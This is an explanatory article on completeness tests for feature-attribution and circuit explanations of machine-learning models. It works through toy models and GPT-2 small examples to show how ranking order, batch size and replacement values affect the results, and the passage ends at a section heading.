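# Completeness tests for feature-attribution explanations: does adding lower-ranked units change model performance?

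## What a completeness test asks

A completeness test checks whether an explanation of a machine-learning model's behaviour leaves anything out. It applies to feature-attribution methods, which score each part of a model, or of its input, by how much it contributed to an output. Sorting the parts by score gives a ranking, and people usually look only at the top of it, such as the brightest pixels of a heatmap, a few highlighted sentences in a film review, or a couple of dozen components inside a language model. To run the test, researchers keep the top-ranked parts, replace the rest with something uninformative, and then restore the replaced parts in order of rank while measuring performance. If performance rises as lower-ranked parts return, the explanation was probably missing something. If performance stays flat, the explanation may be complete, but a flat curve can have other causes,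 and these account for most of the difficulty in completeness testing.

### Units, rankings and kept sets

A unit is any part of the input or model that we can rank and switch off, such as a pixel, a token (a word or piece of a word), a neuron, a learned feature or a connection. The units that an explanation picks out form the kept set, S, and the rest form the complement. The value that stands in for a switched-off unit is its replacement.

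In a first example, from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), the image classifier ResNet50 was shown a photograph of several sheep, and one of its predictions was "cow". The RISE method covers the photograph with many random masks, records the probability of "cow" for each masked version, and scores each pixel by the average probability over the masks that left it visible. The high scores fell on the one black sheep. Here the units are pixels, the kept set is the patch with the black sheep, and the replacement could be flat grey or a blur. A completeness test would show the network the black sheep with the rest of the photograph blurred, compare the probability of "cow" with that for the full photograph, and then check whether restoring the grass and the white sheep changes the probability.

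In a language model, the units can be internal components such as attention heads, which carry information from one word position to another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A head can't be painted grey like part of an image, so the study replaced its output with its average output over sentences of the same template that contained three unrelated names. The head's output then still indicates that a name is present at this point, but not which name. Researchers call a kept set of such internal parts, together with the connections between them, a circuit.

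### Performance and the recovered share

Performance, F, is whatever number measures the behaviour. For the sheep, it is the probability of "cow". For the two names, it is the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong one's. A logit is the raw score that a language model computes for each possible next word before turning the scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the whole of GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

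Three values of F matter: F(M) for the whole model, F(S) for the kept set with everything else replaced, and F(empty) with every unit replaced. The recovered share puts them on one scale:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{F(S) - F(\text{empty})}{F(M) - F(\text{empty})}$$

The score is 0 when the kept units perform no better than keeping no units, and 1 when they perform as well as the whole model. It can exceed 1 if the units left out push the model away from the answer.

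A toy model from *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) takes four on-off inputs and computes 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄. With all four on, F(M) = 1.0. The ranking is x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃. If we keep the top two inputs on and replace the others with 0.5, the average of an input that is on half the time, then F(S) = 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.85. If we replace all four, F(empty) = 0.5. The recovered share is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.70.

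The raw output of 0.85 overstates the kept set's contribution, because the model outputs 0.5 with no units kept. Adding x₁ raises the share to 0.90 and adding x₃ raises it to 1, so the curve rises and the two-unit explanation was incomplete. Replacing units with zero instead of 0.5 would again give the two-unit explanation a share of 0.70. This agreement holds for models that only add up their inputs, but not once units interact.

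### Four questions about one set

"Is this explanation right?" can mean at least four things, and papers on images, on text and on circuits have given them overlapping names.

| Question about the kept set S | What the tester does | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: is S enough by itself? | keeps S and replaces the complement | sufficiency (text), faithfulness (circuits) |
| Necessity: does the behaviour fail without S? | replaces S and keeps the complement | comprehensiveness (text), deletion (images) |
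| Completeness: does S hold every unit the model uses? | looks for units outside S that carry some of the behaviour | completeness (circuits) |
| Minimality: is S free of idle units? | switches off members of S and looks for a change | minimality or sparsity (circuits) |

"Faithfulness" is the most ambiguous of these terms. Circuit papers usually use it to mean a recovered share near 1, while the literature on text and images uses it much more loosely to mean that an explanation reflects what the model relied on.

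Two more toy models from Edin and colleagues show that the questions can have different answers. The first uses OR-gates and outputs 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is on, plus 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is on. The second has the same weights but uses AND-gates, so both inputs of a pair must be on. In both models, all four inputs start on, the kept set is x₁ and x₃, and any input that is removed is set to zero.

The OR model has two identical routes to each part of its answer, and the kept set, x₁ and x₃, includes only one of each. This set alone gives the full output of 1.0, and adding x₂ and x₄ changes nothing. But x₂ and x₄ alone would also give 1.0, so the kept set is sufficient even though it omits half of the routes.

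The results are reversed in the AND model. The kept set is not sufficient, because it gives 0 alone, but it is necessary, because removing it from the whole model also gives 0.

Somebody who wants to predict what happens when x₁ fails, or to disable the behaviour by disabling the units in the explanation, needs to know about x₂, so for those purposes it belongs in the set. Whether the model "uses" x₂ while x₁ is on is partly a matter of definition, since removing x₂ would change nothing in that case.

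Necessity is the question most easily mistaken for completeness. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduce their measure of comprehensiveness with the question "were all features needed to make a prediction selected?" That is close to the completeness question, but the measure tests the necessity of the rationale, the snippets of text that support a prediction. It is the model's probability for its predicted class on the full text minus its probability for the same class with the rationale removed.

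On the OR model, this measure gives the set of x₁ and x₃ a score of 0, which correctly signals a problem. On the AND model, it gives the same set the maximum score of 1.0, although the set lacks two of the four units the model depends on. A sufficiency check would catch that second failure, but the two checks together can still miss a unit. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x₁ is on together with at least one of x₂ and x₃, and the kept set is x₁ and x₂. The kept set alone gives 1 and the remaining units alone give 0, so both checks pass even though x₃ is missing. A removal test detects the omission by switching off x₂ in both the kept set and the whole model. The kept set's output then falls to 0, while the whole model's output stays at 1.

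Completeness and minimality are each easy to achieve alone, since the whole model is a complete explanation of itself and a single useful unit contains nothing idle. An explanation is useful when it does reasonably well on both. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists both, along with faithfulness, as the criteria for evaluating a circuit.

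### The completeness axiom

Attribution papers also use "completeness" for a property of the scores themselves, and this has little to do with the test. The best-known case is Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed. Write f for the model's output, x for the input and x′ for a baseline input such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x, accumulates the gradient of f with respect to each input along the way, and multiplies by how far that input moved:

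$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The completeness axiom requires the scores to add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the completeness axiom as a sanity check on how a method accounts for a model's output, useful when the size of the output matters and not only the top label, as with a model that sets insurance premiums. Many methods satisfy the axiom. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) include Shapley values, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation among them, and call the check, when used as an evaluation, "trivial for methods satisfying it as axiom".

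The axiom constrains only the sum of the scores, so it doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked units can reproduce the output without the others. An example that Sundararajan and colleagues give for another purpose shows this. Suppose f is the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is the smaller, so the gradient falls entirely on x₁, which gets a score of 1 while x₂ gets 0. The scores sum to 1, which is exactly the change in output, so the axiom holds. If we keep x₁, the top-ranked unit, at 1 and return x₂ to its baseline of 0, the output is min(1, 0) = 0. The recovered share is therefore 0, even though x₁ received all of the credit.

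Dividing the credit differently doesn't remove the problem. Shapley values, which average a unit's contribution over every order in which units can be added, give ½ to each input here, yet either input alone still yields nothing. In a model that only adds, such as the first toy model, the kept units' share of the total score equals the recovered share. This equality fails when units interact, as many do in deep networks.

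Even when pixels don't interact, a heatmap's scores can add up exactly to the total they should explain and still be spread thinly over tens of thousands of pixels, of which a reader notices a few hundred.

### From flipped pixels to circuits

The tests began as a way of comparing heatmaps. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) treated a heatmap only as a ranking of image regions, and destroyed the regions in that order, most relevant first. This generalised an earlier procedure that flipped single black-and-white pixels. They overwrote 9-by-9-pixel squares with random values, on 5,040 images from each of three data sets, and measured how fast the classifier's score fell compared with a random order. On one data set, heatmaps built from plain gradients did worse than a random order.

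Samek and colleagues wanted to know whether the top of the ranking was right, so they destroyed the first 100 regions, or 15.7% of each image, and left the rest untouched. Their experiment was not yet a completeness test, which is mostly about the remaining 84%.

Petsiuk and colleagues added the opposite procedure three years later. Their deletion metric removes pixels in order of importance. Their insertion metric starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels in the same order, and measures the area under the rising probability curve. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that inserting the top k of d pixels is the same as deleting the d − k least important ones, provided the replacement is the same. Under that condition, an addition test gives the same results, in reverse order, as a deletion test that starts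 with the lowest-ranked pixels.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted experiments that alter pixels and measure the drop in a model's score. An altered image looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is unusual rather than because the pixels were important. They could find no empirical test that separated such artefacts from faults in the model or the attribution method.

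For text, DeYoung and colleagues paired sufficiency with comprehensiveness, and found that human explanations can be incomplete too. Annotators tend to mark enough evidence to support a label, but not all of it, so for film reviews and some other data sets they had to collect new annotations that covered all the supporting evidence. In 2022, Wang and colleagues extended the question to a model's internal parts by testing whether their circuit for the Mary-and-John task contained all the parts that GPT-2 small uses. They reported that the circuit failed the hardest of their tests.

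### Order, replacement and score

Anyone running a completeness test must choose the order in which to add units, what replaces the units not yet added, and how to score performance. Each choice can change the test's conclusion. Gevaert and colleagues cite evidence that the order of masking and the value that fills the masked pixels both strongly affect the results of image tests.

The order normally follows the attribution ranking from the top down, because the test evaluates that ranking. Units can be added one at a time or in blocks. Adding them in blocks takes less compute and can also reveal a pair of units that affect performance substantially, but only together, like the two inputs of an AND gate.

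The meaning of "switched off" depends on the replacement value. Zero is an arbitrary value for a component whose output normally stays near some other average, and later parts of the network may depend on that average. Wang and colleagues used averages partly because they found that zeros gave noisy results.

What counts as recovery depends on the score used. On the same sentences, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56, ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, and gives the right name a mean probability of 49%. A kept set that halves the logit difference might still put "Mary" ahead of "John" nearly every time, so it would be complete by accuracy but not by logit difference. Raw scores are also hard to compare between models. Edin and colleagues found that on one set of short reviews, the best attainable value of a common deletion score was around 0.3 for one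 model and 0.8 for another, so a result of 0.25 is close to perfect for the first and poor for the second.

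## Running the test: adding units in order of rank

Once a tester has chosen an order, a replacement and a score, the test is a short loop that ends with the whole model running again. The loop is nearly the same for any kind of unit. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, ran it on clinical images, biosignals and text, keeping the top n% of input features as n rose from 0 to 100. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, ran it on the connections inside language models.

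### The procedure

1. Fix the ranking. Compute the attribution scores on one sample of inputs, sort the units, and leave the order alone from then on.
2. Choose the kept set S, which is the top k units of the ranking, and a tolerance, which is the largest change in performance that will count as negligible.
3. Replace every unit in the complement.
4. Measure F(S) on a second sample of inputs, along with F(empty) and F(M).
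5. Restore the next batch of units in the ranking, leaving all the earlier ones in place.
6. Measure F again.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the whole model is back.
8. Report the largest change from F(S) at any point after the cut-off, and the rank at which it occurred.

Write S_j for the top j units of the ranking. The number to report is then

$$\Delta(k) = \max_{j > k} \left| F(S_j) - F(S_k) \right|$$

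Dividing it by F(M) − F(empty) puts it on the same scale as the recovered share. A result above the tolerance means the explanation is incomplete.

The second sample matters because a ranking partly reflects chance features of the sample used to produce it. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored the connections of GPT-2 small on ten samples from the Mary-and-John task. About 9% of the connections with non-zero average scores scored positive in some samples and negative in others. Mueller and colleagues use separate data for finding circuits, tuning methods and testing, and one of their test sets for this task uses names and objects that appear in none of the public data.

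Testers should set the tolerance before they see the curve, or it will drift towards whatever makes the explanation pass. Circuit papers usually set a target for the share of the model's performance that the kept set recovers. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, aim for at least 85%, and *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses 80%. These targets are conventions, and a tester with a practical purpose can do better by asking how large a change would alter a decision. *Feature Selection via Mutual Information* (2019), which addresses the related problem of choosing inputs for a predictor, lets the user set the limit directly. The limit is the most error that the selection may add to that of the best possible predictor using all the inputs.

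Running to the end also checks the code. With the same data and replacement, the curve for every ranking must start at F(empty) and finish at F(M), since order doesn't matter when all the units are out or all are in. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses the removal version of this check, in which the curves for different rankings of attention heads must meet once every head is off. If two addition curves finish at different values, the code has a bug.

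### A model with six units

A toy model with six units is small enough to work through by hand. A or B, or both, give 4. C and D together give 3, and either alone gives nothing. E gives 2. N is a negative unit and gives −1. A switched-off unit contributes nothing, so

$$F = 4\,(A \text{ or } B) + 3\,(C \text{ and } D) + 2E - N$$

The whole model scores 4 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 8, and F(empty) is 0.

One way to rank the units is to switch on each of them by itself. A and B then score 4, E scores 2, C and D score 0, and N scores −1. Adding the units in the order A, B, E, C, D, N produces this curve:

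| Unit restored | A | B | E | C | D | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| F after restoring it | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Change in F | +4 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| Recovered share | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.00 |

The changes don't match the scores. B ties for the top score but adds nothing, because A already supplies the 4. D scored 0 alone but adds 3, because C has already been added. The change at each step depends on which units were added before it. If B had come first, A would have added nothing, and if C had come after D, the gain of 3 would have appeared at C. So a jump at some rank is evidence that the set was incomplete before that step, but it doesn't measure how important that one unit is.

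An explanation that keeps A, B and E has a performance of 6, and the largest later change is 3, when D is added back. That is 0.375 of the performance gap between no units and the whole model, well above any of the tolerances given earlier. Comparing the kept set directly with the whole model would show a difference of only 2, because N offsets part of what C and D contribute.

A stronger negative unit could completely offset the gain from the other added units. If N gave −3 instead of −1, the whole model would score 6, the same as the kept set, and the recovered share would be 1. The curve would still climb to 9 before falling back to 6. Step 8 therefore uses the largest change at any point, not just the change at the end.

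### Why the test should run to the end

Stopping at the first restored unit that adds nothing can leave the explanation incomplete. On the toy model, that rule stops at B and leaves A as the whole explanation, with half of the model's performance. Waiting for two zero gains in a row would get past B and later past C, but it would fail if a third copy of A were ranked next to B. No number of zero gains is safe in general, because a model can contain many copies of the same unit, and a group of units that only works jointly shows no gain until its last member is added.

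Long flat stretches occur in real models too. Hanna and colleagues ranked the 32,491 connections of GPT-2 small with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much performance would change if one connection carried the signal from a different input. On a subject–verb agreement task, in which "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with a plural verb such as "are", the recovered share stayed at zero until the kept set held 1,000 connections. Stopping the test after a few hundred would have made the ranking look worthless. Many of the top-ranked connections led out of attention heads that had no incoming connection in the set, so they carried nothing from the actual sentence. The ranking had also placed too low a connection that the task requires, from the input to the first layer's feed-forward block.

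On the Mary-and-John task, the recovered share levelled off at about 0.6, but the largest set tested had only 2,000 connections, or 6% of the total. Restoring every connection gives a share of exactly 1 by construction, so the missing 0.4 must come from connections further down the ranking. A plateau below 1 therefore always implies a later rise, though not where it happens. In Gao and Gao (2026), *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, 79 attention heads recovered about 60% of a language model's margin for the right answer, while a set of 189 scored higher than the whole model.

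Stopping at a target performance is more defensible than stopping when the gain is zero, but it shows only how few units are enough to reach the target, not what the others would add. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* looks for the smallest circuit that reaches 80% of the whole model's performance, using binary search over sizes from a single connection to 5% of all connections. On the toy model, a test with a 75% target would stop at A, B and E, before the largest remaining change in performance.

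The main reason to stop early is to save compute. A tester with limited compute can instead measure performance at fewer points and still continue until every unit is included. This gives a less detailed curve but still captures the effect of adding the lowest-ranked units.

### Restoring whichever unit helps most

Greedy addition, unlike a fixed order, uses the test results so far to choose the next unit. At each step, it tries every remaining unit and restores the one that raises F most given those already restored. Statisticians call this forward selection and have studied it for decades as a way to choose a model's inputs. *Forward-Backward Selection with Early Dropping* (2017) describes a version with a second phase that can remove variables that no longer help.

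On the toy model, greedy addition starts with A or B, which tie at 4. If it takes A, the best next unit is E, which raises F to 6. This takes fewer steps than the fixed order, which added B before reaching 6. Adding B, C or D alone would then change nothing, and adding N would subtract 1, so the procedure stalls at 6 with a quarter of the whole model's performance missing. Trying the remaining units in pairs solves this, because C and D together add 3 and bring F to 9.

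Forward selection has this weakness wherever it is used. *A Semidefinite Programming Based Search Strategy for Feature Selection with Mutual Information* (2014) explains that the search tries each candidate only alongside the features already chosen, so it will probably pass over two features that carry almost no information on their own, however informative they are as a pair. Searching over pairs would still miss three units that work only together. *A Distance-Based Branch and Bound Feature Selection Algorithm* (2012) gives an example with ten features of two types in which the greedy search chooses the wrong type and can't correct this even by swapping two features at once. Similar examples exist for larger swaps.

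Some related methods have guarantees. *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (2020) proves that when greedy selection builds a small network from a large one's neurons, the small network's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of selection steps. But this procedure can add the same neuron several times, which in effect gives it more weight. A completeness test can only switch a unit on or off, so the guarantee doesn't carry over.

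The fixed order has an advantage here because it restores C even though C adds nothing, so C is already present when D is restored. Greedy addition would also find the pair if it continued after the gains reached zero, since B, C and D are tied and it must eventually add C or D. Looking only one unit ahead does harm when it is combined with a stopping rule, but not otherwise.

Even with pairs, greedy addition ends with A, E, C and D and a score of 9. It leaves out B, which adds nothing while A is on, and N, which lowers the score. Both are parts of the model, and N changes the output whenever it is on. A search for the highest F can therefore leave out the units that make the model do the task worse.

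The fixed order should be used to judge the explanation's own ranking, because greedy addition builds a new ranking as it goes. If the fixed order shows that something is missing, greedy addition starting from the kept set can help to identify what the explanation lacks.

"Greedy" has a second meaning in circuit papers. The greedy search of Hanna and colleagues starts at the model's output and repeatedly adds the connection with the largest attribution score among those that lead into a part already in the circuit. Requiring this link to the circuit only prevents dead ends, meaning connections whose signal never reaches the output. The search doesn't measure performance or update the scores as it builds the circuit, so in the terms used here it is a fixed order with a constraint on which connections can be added.

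That constraint can matter a lot. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) replaced a plain top-k selection with one that keeps the circuit connected. On the Mary-and-John task, the area under the recovery curve rose by 0.81 for one attribution method and by 0.48 for another. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the greedy search with an exact solver, which found sets with much higher total attribution scores but only modestly better recovery. They take this as a sign that the scores don't closely match the connections' true importance.

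### When the ranking comes from removal

Many attribution methods start from the opposite end. They take the whole model, switch off one unit, and record how far performance falls. On the toy model, removing C or D costs 3 and removing E costs 2. Removing A costs nothing because B takes over, and the same goes for B. Removing N raises the score by 1, so its own score is −1. The order is now C, D, E, A, B, N:

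| Unit restored | C | D | E | A | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score by removal | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| F after restoring it | 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Change in F | 0 | +3 | +2 | +4 | 0 | −1 |

The fourth unit added has a score of 0 but produces the largest single gain. An explanation that kept every unit with a positive score would include only C, D and E and have a recovered share of 5/8. Adding the next unit would raise that share to 9/8. A rule that stops at the first zero gain would do even worse than before, because it would stop at the first unit, C, which adds nothing by itself.

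Single addition thus fails on pairs of units that must act together, giving neither any credit, but gives full credit to both copies of a redundant unit. Single removal does the reverse. The feature-selection literature reports the same pattern. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) warns that removing one of several correlated attributes may make no difference. In an example from *A Semidefinite Programming Based Search Strategy for Feature Selection with Mutual Information*, backward elimination keeps two features that cooperate and discards two that would have been better. Forward and backward selection can even rank features in opposite orders. *Stepwise regression for unsupervised learning* (2017) describes weakly correlated features for which the first one that forward selection picks is also the first that backward selection drops.

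The ranking method affects which important units are likely to be missed. Ranking by removal may leave large redundant contributions in the tail, while ranking by single addition may leave units there that only work jointly. Running the test in both orders on the same model takes twice as much compute, but a kept set that passes in one order may fail in the other.

The ranking also depends on whether units are sorted by signed score or by absolute size. Sorting by signed score puts N last. Sorting by absolute size, as Hanna and colleagues do so that negative units aren't lost, moves N ahead of C and D in the single-addition ranking. The order A, B, E, N, C, D then gives 4, 4, 6, 5, 5, 8. The curve never rises above the whole model, but it dips from 6 to 5 when N is added. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, several curves fall below zero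 at sizes under 1,000 connections, meaning those sets do worse than a model with every connection replaced, probably because the connections were also ranked by absolute size.

Dips also break binary search, which works only if every set larger than a passing one also passes. With a target of 75%, or 6 points, this order passes at three units, fails at four and five, and passes again at six. A search that tries four units first will move upwards and return the whole model.

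### Cost and batch size

The cost of a test is mostly the number of times that F has to be measured, where each measurement is a run over the whole test sample. For n units, after the initial measurement of F(empty), the counts are:

| Procedure | Measurements | 6 toy units | 144 heads | 32,491 connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, one at a time | n | 6 | 144 | 32,491 |
| Fixed order, batches of b = 10 | n/b, rounded up | 1 | 15 | 3,250 |
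| Greedy, one at a time | n(n + 1)/2 | 21 | 10,440 | about 528 million |
| Every possible subset | 2ⁿ | 64 | about 2 × 10⁴³ | a number with 9,781 digits |

The 144 heads and 32,491 connections are from GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. Greedy addition is practical for its heads but not for its connections. Even for the heads, also trying pairs would add 10,296 measurements in the first step alone. Testing every subset would settle questions about joint effects, but it is feasible only for toy models. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) say they silence one neuron at a time in image classifiers because the number of subsets grows exponentially.

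Ranking the connections also takes compute. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that measuring each connection's effect directly takes one forward pass per connection, whereas gradient methods estimate all the scores in a single backward pass. With a gradient ranking, the addition test becomes the slower step. Hanna and colleagues found that measuring recovery was the slowest step in models with 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters, and they cut their test samples for those models to 100 examples per task. Using fewer examples saves compute but makes each measured point noisier, so the tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for the noise.

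Larger batches need fewer evaluations, but they hide changes within each batch. Restoring the toy units in pairs, in the order A, B, E, C, D, N, gives scores of 4, 6, 8. The curve seems to climb smoothly to the whole model's score. The peak of 9 is missing because D and N were restored together, so their +3 and −1 appear as a single gain of 2. If N gave −3, the last batch would show no change.

Most published tests use batches that grow with rank. Hanna and colleagues measured sets of 30 to 100 connections in steps of ten, then sets of up to 1,000 in steps of a hundred. Mueller and colleagues used ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, including 1%, 10% and 50%. This spacing works well for comparing how quickly the top-ranked connections in different rankings recover performance, but less well for testing completeness. In GPT-2 small, the step from 50% to 100% restores about 16,000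 connections at once, so the test will miss any gains and losses among them that cancel out.

A reasonable compromise is to use small batches just after the cut-off, where the next most likely omissions are, and larger ones further down. If F changes by more than the tolerance within a batch, the tester can split that batch in half and measure again, repeating until the rank of the change is clear. This won't catch units whose effects cancel out within a batch, because F barely changes. As a precaution, the tester can run a second pass with the batch boundaries shifted by half a batch, which takes little extra computation and separates many of the units that the first pass restored together.

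## Choosing what replaces the units left out

Every point on an addition curve except the last depends on the values that replace the missing units, and changing those values can reverse the result. For example, suppose unit s carries a signal, unit g stays near 10 on every input, and a later part of the model outputs max(0, s + g − 10). On the input being tested, s is 2 and g is 10, so the whole model outputs 2. Over a set of reference inputs, s averages 0 and g averages 10.

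Suppose the explanation keeps only s. If the tester replaces g with zero, the output is max(0, 2 + 0 − 10) = 0, and the recovered share is 0. If the tester replaces g with its average, the output is 2 and the share is 1. F(empty) is 0 in both cases. Unit g holds no information about this input, but the rest of the model relies on g being at its usual level. Replacing g with zero tests whether the model needs g at all, while replacing it with its average tests whether the model needs any information g carries about this input.

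### What each replacement erases

Setting a unit to zero erases the most, because it removes both the unit's information about the current input and the level it holds on every input. This needs no reference data, but for pixels, zero is black under one common scaling and mid-grey under another. Black isn't always neutral either. A brain scan has a black background, so a black patch placed there changes nothing.

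Replacing a unit's output with its average over a set of reference inputs erases less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that averaging deletes the information that varies across those inputs and preserves whatever is constant. In the Mary-and-John task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same template, so the replaced heads still carried the template's grammar. Averaging over ordinary web text would erase much of that grammar too, and units below the cut-off that process grammar could then appear to be missing parts. The result therefore depends on the reference set, which the tester should report. An average can also be a value that later parts of the model never receive in normal use. For example, a unit that outputs either +1 or −1 may average 0.

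Resampling avoids impossible values by copying each replacement from a run on another input, called the donor. Miller and colleagues pair the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with a donor of the form "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The unit really produces each copied value, but the mixture of values from two sentences is still artificial.

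The choice of donor also changes F(empty), the bottom of the scale. With the Gary-and-Nora donor, the model favours neither John nor Mary, so F(empty) is about 0, and a recovered share of 0.5 means half of the whole model's logit difference of 3.56, or 1.78. If the donor is instead "Mary bought flowers for", the right answer is John, and copying every unit from it gives a logit difference of about −3.56. The same share of 0.5 then means a logit difference of 0, with no preference between the names.

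Results from a single donor are also noisy. In the two-unit example, donors with g at 9 and 11 give outputs of 1 and 3. Their average is 2, the same as the whole model's output, though neither run matches it. Testers who resample should use several donors per input and look at both the average and the spread.

Imputation estimates the missing pixels from their neighbours. The simplest versions take a weighted average of the nearest visible pixels, and more elaborate ones use a second, generative model to fill in realistic content. Imputation loses local detail but preserves colour, brightness and any shape that the visible pixels imply. If a thin strip of a sheep's back is removed, imputation restores it almost unchanged. If only the black sheep is visible, neighbour averaging spreads its dark colour across the field, while a generative model might produce a plausible field with more sheep.

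Imputation estimates missing pixels from their neighbours, so it can put back the evidence that the tester meant to remove. Restoring the real pixels then changes the model's performance little, and the explanation looks complete. Imputation also makes the individual steps harder to interpret, because each step restores some pixels and re-estimates others, whereas zeros, averages and donor values can stay fixed throughout the test.

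A variant called marginalisation tries several plausible replacements for the omitted units and averages the model's outputs over them, so the result doesn't depend on a single guess. The computation needed for each measurement grows with the number of replacements.

### Whole units or single connections

The tester has to choose how much of the model each replacement affects, as well as the replacement value. Replacing an attention head changes what every later part of the model receives from that head, while replacing a connection changes what only one later part receives. Miller and colleagues describe an even finer option, replacing whole paths from input to output, but it is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

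Whole-unit tests can fail to detect that an explanation omits a connection. Suppose an explanation is that head A acts through head B, and it includes two connections, from A to B and from B to the output. In the actual model, this path contributes 1 to the output, and a direct connection from A to the output contributes 3. If replaced signals contribute nothing, a whole-unit test that keeps A and B gives the full output of 4, a recovered share of 1, because keeping A also keeps its direct connection to the output. A connection test keeps only the two connections in the explanation and gives an output of 1, a recovered share of 0.25. Restoring the direct connection adds the other 3.

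Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured this effect in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The researchers found circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections one by one as long as the output barely changes. They ran it under five conditions that differed in how common the words were, and called the connections kept in all five the universal core.

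Accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models when only those connections were intact, and from 0.51 to 0.99 when every outgoing connection of the same units was intact. The difference between the two accuracies was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this gap inflation, which is fair when the explanation makes a claim about connections. If it names only heads, keeping all of their connections is the right test. A study's results can mislead when it makes a claim about one but tests the other. Miller and colleagues point out that the published Mary-and-John circuit consists of specific connections, but Wang and colleagues scored it by replacing whole heads, so their scores can't establish that the named connections are enough.

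A similar leak occurs in the reverse procedure, where the tester runs the model on a donor input and inserts the kept units' original values. The original signal can then travel along connections outside the kept set. Running the model on the original input and replacing the values on all connections outside the set with donor values prevents this.

Connection tests are finer and check the explanation's claims more strictly, but they also give the kept units more unusual inputs. A kept head might receive its original signal from two named sources and replaced signals from all the others, a mixture that never occurs in normal use.

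### Inputs unlike the training data

An input is out of distribution if it doesn't come from the kind of data the model trained on. Photographs with most of the pixels blacked out are an obvious case.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares several ways to handle words left out of a text: deleting them, replacing them with a special mask token or a vector of zeros, blocking the model's attention to them, and averaging predictions over words that could fill the gap. Some of these methods produced inputs less like the training data than others did, but none eliminated the out-of-distribution problem.

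The usual objection, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised for images, is that performance may drop because the input is strange, not because information was lost. Hase and colleagues consider this argument too weak. They reply that, for one trained model, replacing some words clearly caused the prediction to change. A model trained on such inputs might have predicted something else, but it would be a different model.

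Their own argument is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but unfamiliar inputs let other factors affect it. Their example is a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Removing the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in that training, so the prediction depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings. Suppose two training runs differ only in their random seed, and both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the mask token gets 0.5 in one run and 0.9 in the other, the word's importance is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

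The replacement does cause the drop, as Hase and colleagues say, but that doesn't make the drop valid evidence about how the model works on normal inputs, which is how a completeness test uses it. In the two-unit example, setting g to zero causes the output to fall to 0 even though g carries no information about the input.

The objection also suggests that a curve is likely to make a complete explanation look incomplete. Inputs are least like normal inputs at the left-hand end, where nearly everything is missing, and become more normal as units return. Performance can therefore rise even if the returning units contain no evidence for the answer. Hase and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the model on reduced inputs, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average.

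#### Missingness bias

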